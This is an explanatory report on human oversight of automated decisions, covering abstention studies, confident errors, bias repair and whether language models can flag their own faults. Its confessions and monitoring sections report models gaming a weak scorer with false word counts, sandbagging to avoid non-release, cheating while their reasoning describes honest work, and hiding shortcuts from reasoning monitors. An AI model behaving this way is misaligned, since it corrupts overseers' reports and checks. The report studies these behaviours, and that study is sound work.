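Simulations of abstention usually assume that people who receive a case decide it as they would have without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes with different treatments. The first three descriptions came without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could treat every wrong prediction as doubtful, along with a few correct ones to make the filter more realistic. The table covers only the doubtful predictions.

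| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used similar tools before missed only 2 percentage points more treatments than without AI, but they were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason. The study did not test warning flags, so it does not show whether Sargeant and colleagues' alternative is better.

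*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied software in use in German breast cancer screening, covering 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal and made no prediction on most of the rest. It also showed an alert when a radiologist had judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cancers. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it.

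The "normal" tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists using the diagnosis software found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations it had tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists could not see the software's markings while reading, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000. One explanation is that people look less carefully at a scan marked normal. However, the numbers are small, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some of the study's authors work for the company that sells it.

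People sometimes disregard a system's recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Participants picked the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the system rated that person much higher. But they followed a system that favoured men and Germans as often as one that ignored sex and nationality. They slightly favoured women when choosing without AI, but favoured men when using the discriminatory system.

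*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate, and for some families they could consult a risk score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams discussed each case together, with details of the new allegation that the model lacked, and did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

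These studies test different things, and only Jabbour and colleagues measured the effect of telling people that a system had abstained. But the results suggest that a handover works best when the reviewer has information the model lacks. A caseworker who has two minutes to read the same form the model could not classify may do no better than the model.

### Three errors that high confidence hides

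*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If a system hands over only its least confident decisions, reviewers never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a case is unlike its training data. Suppose a lender trained a simple model on borrowers who earned £10,000 to £40,000. The model calculates the log-odds of repayment as income divided by £10,000, minus 2. An applicant who earns £12,000 has an estimated 31% chance of repaying. If she accidentally types £120,000, the estimate rises above 99.99%, although the lender has never had a borrower with that income. A separate check for incomes outside the training range would catch this error but miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Conformal prediction doesn't solve the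 problem either, because its guarantee covers only new cases from the same population as the old ones.

A system can also predict the wrong target accurately, as a health-care algorithm did when it predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. The score in Grimon and Mills's trial predicted whether a child would go into foster care, which is partly a decision by officials. As with the re-arrest records discussed earlier, removal rates can differ between groups of children who face the same danger. A model that predicts those rates correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not show that the danger is equal.

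The third error is a gap between groups in which no single decision looks wrong. Suppose a lender's model's confidence is 92% for every refusal and 95% for every approval, and both figures are accurate in both groups. If the system hands over only cases with confidence below 90%, it hands over none.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 100 | 400 |
| Of those, creditworthy | 8 | 32 |
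| Approved | 900 | 600 |
| Of those, creditworthy | 855 | 570 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 0.9% | 5.3% |

A creditworthy applicant in group B is almost six times as likely to be refused as one in the other group, even though refusals are equally reliable in both.

Nobody could find this gap by reading individual files, as with the employer's screening tool. To flag it, a system needs a record of many decisions that includes each applicant's group, and a standard from outside the model. Somebody also has to decide that the share of creditworthy people who are refused matters more than the reliability of each refusal. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that human overseers cannot judge whether a decision is biased without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

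Engineers can build both parts into a system, as in the fairness monitors described earlier. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, designed a classifier that hands over decisions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones. It checks each prediction against rules that describe discriminatory patterns and compares the applicant with similar people from other groups. The classifier uses much more than a confidence score, but people still have to choose which groups to protect and what counts as similar.

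A cheaper safeguard is to extend the random audit described earlier to confident decisions. If the lender in the table had 20,000 applicants a year, half from each group, a 2% sample would be 400 files. If reviewers could recognise creditworthy applicants from those files, they would find about two wrong refusals in group A and six in group B. That difference could still be chance, but after three years the totals would be about five and nineteen, which would be much stronger evidence. Mixing the sampled files, unmarked, with the handed-over ones would also prevent reviewers from treating the handover as a hint.

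## Whether language models can flag their own harmful outputs

Organisations use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise files, draft decision letters and answer applicants' questions. A classifier that chooses between "approve" and "refuse" can pass a case to a person when its confidence is low. But a language model writes a letter one short piece at a time, so the letter has no single confidence score, and it may contain one false sentence among twenty true ones. Developers have therefore looked for other ways to catch bad outputs, including asking the model itself to flag them.

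Suppose a council uses a language model to answer questions about benefits. A resident asks about the discount on water bills, and the model replies that her income is too high. The council could check the answer in four ways:

- send it back to the same model and ask what is wrong with it (self-review)
- use a model whose developer has trained it to write a separate report on its own faults after each answer (a confession)
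- pass it through an output classifier, a separate model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable
- use an internal monitor, a tool that reads the numbers a model computes while it writes

| Check | What the checker has that the model lacked while writing | What the checker may still lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-review | The finished answer, and a question about its faults | Any fact missing from the conversation |
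| Confession | The finished answer, and training that rewards only honesty about it | Any fact missing from the conversation |
| Output classifier | Labelled examples of bad answers to other people | The model's internal activity |
| Internal monitor | Nothing new about the resident's case, but a view of activity that the model never put into words | Any fact the model never had |

### The argument that self-flagging adds nothing

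A sceptic could reason as follows. To flag a harmful answer, a model must recognise the harm. If it had recognised the harm while writing, it would have written something else. The harmful answers that reach residents are therefore the ones the model cannot recognise, and asking it about them is a waste of time. ("Recognise" here means only that the model would label the answer as harmful if somebody asked.)

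The sceptic's argument assumes that a model can recognise harmful output as well while writing it as it can afterwards, and that it avoids any harm it recognises. Experiments contradict both assumptions. The sceptic has a stronger case that a model cannot flag harms it has no means of recognising, which include many errors in decisions about people.

### Reviewing a finished answer

Checking can be much easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 may take dozens of attempts, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one. Order matters too. The council's model might begin its letter with "You do not qualify", then add up the resident's income and get £14,200, which is below the £15,000 limit. On a second pass, the same model could notice that the sum contradicts the opening sentence. (Models that reason at length before they answer make fewer mistakes of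 this sort, because they do the sum first.)

Many decisions are as hard to check as to make. For example, checking a decision about whether a resident had a reasonable excuse for missing an appointment requires knowing the same facts and interpreting the same rules as making it.

Early tests of self-review were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to look for problems in their own answers and revise them without outside help. On school maths questions, one round of review lowered the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, from 95.5% to 91.5%. Accuracy can fall even if the review finds many real errors. At 95.5% accuracy, 45 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. If the review corrected half of those but spoiled 6.5% of the 955 right ones, it would fix about 22 answers and break about 62, lowering accuracy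 to about 91.5%.

Later work suggests that models missed some errors because they did not check for them, rather than because they could not recognise them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical mistakes in the user's message and in the model's own earlier text. The 14 models tested often corrected a mistake in the user's message but not the same mistake in their own text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced this by 89.3%. Contrary to the sceptic's argument, the models could evidently recognise most of these errors once prompted to check. However, the mistakes were planted, and may be easier to recognise than those that come from the model's own misunderstanding.

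### Rewards for guessing

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it can lead a model to give an answer it could have flagged. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 20% chance of guessing right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing, so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer lost half a point, guessing would earn 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 points on average, and training would favour "I don't know".

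Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the firm counts the share that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for the accuracy of its factual knowledge. Yet at its maximum effort setting in November 2026, Astra guessed on 59% of the questions that it could not answer correctly. In the firm's late-October tests, the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

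If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a guessing rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, while a rate of 4% means one or two. The comparison is rough because each model failed its own set of questions. A low rate could also come from better recognition of gaps in knowledge as well as from different rewards. Even so, a council that chose the most knowledgeable model could get many more false answers than one that chose a model that knew somewhat less and declined to answer more often.

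### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to reward honesty separately from everything else. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model:

1. The model answers a request and receives its usual reward, which depends on correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message then asks for a report. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, explicit or implied, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
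3. A second model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the original answer.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect a model to report honestly on its own cheating when the report is scored separately from the answer. Suppose a model writes a program that is scored by running tests. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance, so training favours the cheat. But if the scorer of the report accepts a false denial half the time and an account of exactly how the program cheats 80% of the time, the truthful report scores higher. With one point available for the program and one for the report, cheating and admitting it scores 1.3 points on average, cheating and denying it scores 1.0, and an honest attempt with an honest report scores 0.9. The scheme therefore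 makes cheating visible but does nothing to discourage it.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both another model's answers and its reports on them. A typical task was to write a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The scoring model was bad at counting, and the model in training learned to exploit this by printing "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its length. One sentence marked "(12)" in the published example has 20 words. In its report on that letter, the model said it had failed to follow the word-count instruction. As training went on, the scorer caught fewer of the faulty letters, while the model confessed to a growing share of them, eventually nearly 100%. The experiment shows that a model can produce a fault even when it is able to recognise it.

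In the headline result, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This appears to be a share of all tests, including those in which the model behaved well. A council that wants to know how much misbehaviour it would miss needs the share of violations that went unconfessed. That share would be 10% if the model broke its instructions in 44% of tests, but 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

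In almost all the misses, the model was confused, because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not recognized its mistake. OpenAI presents this as reassuring because it means the model rarely misled anyone on purpose. It is less reassuring for decisions about benefits, because a model that applied last year's income limit by mistake would list that limit in its confession as an instruction it had followed.

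Barak and colleagues later compared reports from before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to call the behaviour a failure, while the untrained one had more often been unsure whether it had happened. Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. Some models respond by deliberately answering badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In most of the missed cases, the model reported that its answers were wrong but did not give the reason. Staff reading such a report would know not to trust the answers, but might attribute them to a gap in the model's knowledge.

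The case for expecting honesty is weaker when a report leaves out faults. An admission is easy to verify because it identifies the fault, but verifying a report of no faults requires checking the whole answer, which was too hard in the first place. The same problem arises when a report mentions a trivial slip and omits a serious one. If the scorer seldom notices omissions, training may reward them. This did not happen much in OpenAI's tests, but the experiments were small, and the company describes the method as a proof of concept.

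Confessions also cover only what the model is asked to report. Barak and colleagues compared confessions with the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer, testing how well each helped a separate model detect particular influences on the answer. The reasoning was often more useful, although confessions improved the results in some cases. Some of the tests looked for the influence of a hint rather than for wrongdoing, which put confessions at a disadvantage. Barak and colleagues point out that written reasoning can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions, however, still work for models that write no reasoning.

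### Penalties that teach silence

Developers who find evidence of cheating in a model's reasoning may want to penalise the reasoning itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant to apply only to the model's solutions, but it also applied to the written reasoning.

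Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

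Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features means it took 126 at the end.

| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have found slightly fewer shortcuts, although the true number had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run without the error, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less often, although one pair of runs is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. None of Google's released models came from the faulty run, and the company cites the run as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

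A model's reasoning can also be misleading when nobody has penalised it for admitting to cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained openly available models on programming tasks that they could cheat on. In runs that used a common penalty to keep a model's outputs close to those it produced before training, models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt. One plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

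OpenAI's design guards against this by keeping the reward for a confession separate from the reward for the answer. That separation can break down once a model is in use. Suppose a company finds 100 kinds of fault in its model, of which the model confesses to 80, and each round of retraining removes half of the confessed faults. After one round, 40 confessed and 20 unconfessed faults remain, and after two rounds, 20 of each remain. The model now has fewer faults, but its confessions are a poorer guide to them because it confesses to only 50%, down from 80%, even though nobody has punished it for confessing.

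Buyers could also discourage self-reporting. A council that compared two models by counting the errors each one reported in its own outputs would tend to choose the one that reported fewer. It would do better to find each model's errors some other way, such as through appeals or a random audit, and compare the share that each had reported.

### How many flags are right

An output classifier avoids the incentive problem because it checks answers it didn't write. But like confessions and every other check for rare events, it can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the council's model writes 10,000 answers a month, of which 1% are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful answers and 495 harmless ones each month.

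| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. Reducing false alarms would raise that share far more than catching more of the harmful answers. Catching all of them would raise it to only about 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%.

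Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged answer. If staff read flagged answers before they go out, the classifier is useful, because about one in seven of the answers they read is harmful, instead of one in a hundred. If the software blocks flagged answers, 495 residents a month don't get a good answer. Staff who see six false alarms for every real one may also start approving flagged answers without checking them properly.

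The 10 missed answers are scattered among 9,415 unflagged ones, so the council would have to read about 2,440 of these, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one. If the classifier fails to catch a new kind of harm, the council could therefore take a long time to notice unless residents complain.

The council could also combine several signals, such as how much the model's answer changes on a second attempt, how improbable its wording is, and whether another model agrees with it. As with repeated significance tests, each extra signal adds false alarms, so the council would have to divide a 5% allowance for false alarms among the three, at about 1.7% each. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) applies a similar approach to detecting hallucinations, which are confident answers that are false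 or nonsensical, and reports that it performed well against the leading alternatives in extensive experiments.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some limits on detecting false outputs are mathematical. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that detection is impossible in most settings if the detector learns only from correct statements. They show that the task is equivalent to language identification, an older problem in which a learner sees examples from an unknown set and must work out which set it is. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that this is often impossible.

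A small example shows why. Each positive whole number stands for a statement, and either all of them are true or only those from 1 up to some unknown limit are. The model can output any positive number, so it sometimes produces falsehoods only if there is a limit. The detector receives true numbers one at a time, in any order and with repeats, and must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model produces falsehoods.

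Suppose the detector has been given only the numbers 1 to 5, many times over, and reports that the limit is 5 and the model produces falsehoods. It is then given 6, 7, and so on into the thousands. At some point it has to report that there is no limit, because otherwise it would be wrong if there were none. But the numbers may then stop growing at, say, 4,000, and after enough repeats the detector has to change its verdict again. Some sequence of true examples will therefore keep it switching forever.

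Labelled errors remove the difficulty. If the detector also sees false numbers marked as false, it can assume that the model is sound until it sees one that the model could have produced. Suppose the true numbers stop at 5. The label "6 is false" will arrive sooner or later, and the detector will be right from then on. If there is no limit, no such label arrives and the detector's assumption was right from the start. Karbasi and colleagues prove that labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection of candidate truths, meaning one that can be put in a numbered list.

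The council's classifier can still be useful despite the theorem. The theorem concerns a detector that must get the final verdict right whichever candidate is true, and a classifier that catches 90% of the false statements in ordinary letters can be worth having even if it falls short of that standard. The positive half of the theorem offers little assurance in practice, because it guarantees only eventual success, with no limit on how many labelled errors that takes, and a council may collect only a few dozen a year. The theorem also applies to any detector, whether or not it is the model that produced the text, so it is not evidence against self-flagging in particular.

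The finding does support spending money on labels, because detecting errors is usually impossible for a checker trained only on letters the organisation believes to be good. Successful appeals, expert reviews and random audits all produce labelled examples of errors.

### Shared blind spots

A checker's value depends on which errors it misses as well as how many. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and staff correct every error the checker flags. A checker that misses 20% of the errors leaves 10 wrong answers, or 1% of the total. If it misses 80% because it shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answers, 40 remain, or 4%.

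The difference grows with each extra checker. A second independent checker that also missed 20% would leave two wrong answers in 1,000. A second copy of the checker with the shared blind spots would leave close to 40, because it would miss nearly all the same errors.

Using another company's model to check outputs may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but another model may be less likely to detect the ones that remain.

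This can also mislead a council that tests a checker before relying on it. If staff insert 100 invented mistakes into old letters and the checker finds 80, they will expect it to leave 1% of answers wrong. But the checker could be worst at finding the errors the writing model really makes. Past errors that residents or auditors found are a fairer test, although they leave out errors nobody has found yet.

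The surest way to make a checker independent is to give it different information. A ten-line program that compares the figure in each letter with the current income limit in the council's records would catch every letter based on last year's limit. A panel of language models with the same outdated information would approve those letters, despite being far more capable than the program.

### Reading internal activity

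Internal monitors examine a model's computations instead of relying on what it writes about itself. While producing text, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that people cannot read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate activations into ordinary language using two copies of the model. One copy turns a list of numbers into a short description, and the other is trained to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers.

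During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so in its output. The sceptic's argument does not cover such cases, where a model's internal activity represents something that never appears in what it writes. However, the training does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so a description could be plausible but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods.

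Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its live systems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says this work is urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider its internal monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

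A council that uses a commercial model over the internet usually could not build a monitor that reads the model's activations, because providers rarely give customers access to them. It would have to rely on the provider's own monitoring, which may look for sabotage or dangerous misuse rather than unfair benefit decisions.

### Bias and missing facts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that commercial and openly available models showed bias when screening job candidates, and that nothing in the models' written reasoning revealed it. Once the instructions included realistic details, such as a company description and a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for equally qualified groups differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They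 could also infer a candidate's background from cues such as the college attended.

Few tests in hiring, credit or medicine go on to ask a model whether its own decision was biased. A model with only one candidate's file would struggle to answer, as would a human reviewer. The model's internal activity offers a little more evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of this activity could reveal characteristics of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model had inferred from context. An employer who saw such a description would know that the model had this information, but not whether it had changed the decision.

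A better check would give the reviewer a second decision on an altered file, which the original model never had. The employer can change the candidate's name from Emily to James, keep everything else the same, and run the model again. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same file, and 12 in every 100 women would get a different decision under a man's name. The rerun would flag only those 12 cases. Software could do this for every candidate with roughly twice the computation. The check would miss any bias that works through the candidate's college or hobbies unless the employer altered those as well, and its results would be harder to interpret if the model's answers varied between runs.

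A language model cannot detect an error that depends on a fact missing from the conversation. A model that drafts eviction notices for a housing association cannot detect that a tenant fell behind on her rent because she was in hospital if nobody recorded it. It also cannot detect that the income limit changed in April if its instructions still contain the old one. The model could still list the facts on which each answer depends. For example, the tenant's letter could state that the decision assumes an income limit of £15,000, so that she or a clerk with the current rules could check it.

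## Repairing the model

When an organisation confirms an error, it rarely learns where the fault lies. Suppose a benefits office discovers that its investigators have visited 15% of honest applicants in its northern district and 10% of those elsewhere. At least five faults could produce those figures, and each needs a different repair.

| Possible cause | How the office could check | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
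| Wrong target: the model predicts which cases past investigators opened, and they opened more in the north | Compare the scores with the results of a random audit | Train the model on a better target |
| Poor data: northern employers report wages late | Compare a sample of files with payslips | Correct the data |
| Bad threshold: a manager lowered the northern cut-off during a fraud campaign and never restored it | Recalculate the error rates at other cut-offs | Move the threshold |
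| Software fault: an update misreads the dates on northern forms | Work through some cases by hand, and look for a jump on the day of the update | Fix the code or restore the old version |
| Staff practice: northern staff act on every flag, while staff elsewhere dismiss a third | Compare the system's flags with the visits that followed | Change the instructions or the training |

The wrong repair can still improve the figures. If late wage reports are the cause, raising the northern threshold could bring the rate down to 10%. But the people with outdated records would still have the wrong scores, and the office would miss more real overpayments among everyone else.

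A model can also have a suitable target and data but rely on the wrong inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. The model could therefore perform differently for people who seldom see a doctor, and more data of the same kind would not fix that.

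### Choosing a repair

The times in this table are rough estimates for an ordinary scoring system.

| Repair | Time to take effect | Main side effect | What the organisation needs first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend the system | Hours | Delays, and a return to staff errors | Reason to think the harm is serious |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours | Loses the update's improvements as well | A saved version without the fault |
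| Move a threshold | Days | Fewer wrong flags but more missed cases, or the reverse | Correct answers for cases near the new cut-off |
| Patch one group | Weeks | May harm people who also belong to another group | Enough test cases from that group |
| Retrain on better data | Weeks or months | Changes decisions that were right before | Representative cases with correct answers |
| Change the target | Months | Changes who counts as deserving help | An outcome closer to the system's purpose |

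Suspension needs the least evidence, so an organisation can do it while still looking for the cause. The suspension has to cover every route to the faulty decision, and Australia's first pause on payment cancellations missed at least one. A rollback would not have helped in Australia, because every earlier version of the software applied the old rule.

Retraining can preserve a fault if the new data come from the faulty system. For example, a lender observes repayment only for applicants it approved (the "selective labels" problem), so the data used to train the new model don't show which refusals were wrong.

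### The health-cost algorithm

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals and insurers use software to pick the patients likely to need the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of these products while it was in use. Such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

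The researchers had the product's inputs and scores, medical records and costs for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

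The fault was in the target, because the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost and the hospital used that prediction as a measure of need. Race was not one of the inputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

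The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. The product would probably have passed a bias test before release that compared predicted with actual costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Somebody had to compare the scores with patients' health to find the error.

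The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. These swaps raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining had a smaller effect. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

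| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

No model in the table is best in every column, so a hospital has to decide what its programme is for and cannot choose on accuracy alone. A hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients would choose the first model, and one that wants to find sick patients would choose the last.

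Doctors corrected little of the error. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

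That result came from stored data. The 2019 paper describes a plan to include improvements in a future version but reports no measurements from live use. A later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, still describes such tools as often designed to predict spending, and examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients they select. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an insurer that used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management. So the technique is well known, but the 84% is not evidence of the current state of the industry.

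### Patching one group at a time

A new target means a new model. A patch keeps the old model and changes its decisions for one group. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a procedure for accepting patches from the public:

1. A participant submits a rule that defines a group, and a model that makes fewer errors on that group.
2. The organisation tests the submission on cases the participant has not seen. It multiplies the group's share of all cases by the reduction in the group's error rate.
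3. It accepts the patch if the result is at least a set amount, *e*.
4. The new model then decides cases in the group, and the old model decides all the others.

Decisions outside the group stay the same, so

new overall error = old overall error − (group's share × reduction in its error rate)

Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants, and a patch lowers the group's error rate from 15% to 10%. The overall error rate falls by 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one percentage point. If *e* is 0.01, the patch just qualifies.

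Each accepted patch lowers the overall error by at least *e*, and the error cannot fall below zero, so a model can receive at most 1/*e* patches. If *e* is 0.01, the limit is 100 patches, and a model that starts with an error rate of 12% can receive at most 12. This also limits the cost of the scheme. If the organisation pays £1,000 for each percentage point of overall improvement, it will pay at most £12,000 for that model.

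The participant has to supply a better model because some groups are difficult for any model. For example, a face recognition system will make many errors on blurry photographs, but pointing that out does not help anyone fix the system.

Because groups overlap, a later patch can undo an earlier one. For example, a lender that has already patched its model for women might then accept a patch for people aged 60 and over that helps older men but harms older women.

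| Errors among | Before the age patch | After it | After a further repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 women under 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 150 women aged 60 and over | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| 350 men under 60 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 150 men aged 60 and over | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| All 1,000 applicants | 120 | 100 | 80 |

The overall error fell from 12% to 10%, but women's errors rose from 60 to 80. To catch such increases, the program compares the new model with every earlier version on each group that already has a patch. Women had fewer errors before the age patch, so the program uses the earlier version for them, while older men keep the improvement.

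The protection is approximate, because a group's final error rate can exceed its lowest earlier level by up to *e* divided by the group's share of applicants. With *e* at 0.01, that is 2 percentage points for women, who are half of the applicants. For the group of 20% it is 5 points, enough to cancel the whole benefit of its patch. A group of 2% has almost no protection, since its error rate could end up 50 points higher.

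Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the procedure on US census data with 11 groups defined by race, sex and age. Error rates did not rise for groups that already had a patch, though the program often needed the further repairs to prevent this. They also submitted the same groups in two different orders for a task about employment in New York. Changing the order changed the final overall error rate by only 0.04 points, but it changed the error rate for Black people by 6.5 points.

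### Where patches fail

The organisation may have too few cases to test a patch. If a group makes up 20% of 200 test cases, it has 40 people, and a fall in its error rate from 15% to 10% means four errors instead of six. That could easily be luck. With 2,000 cases, the same fall would mean 40 errors instead of 60, which is much stronger evidence that the patch helped.

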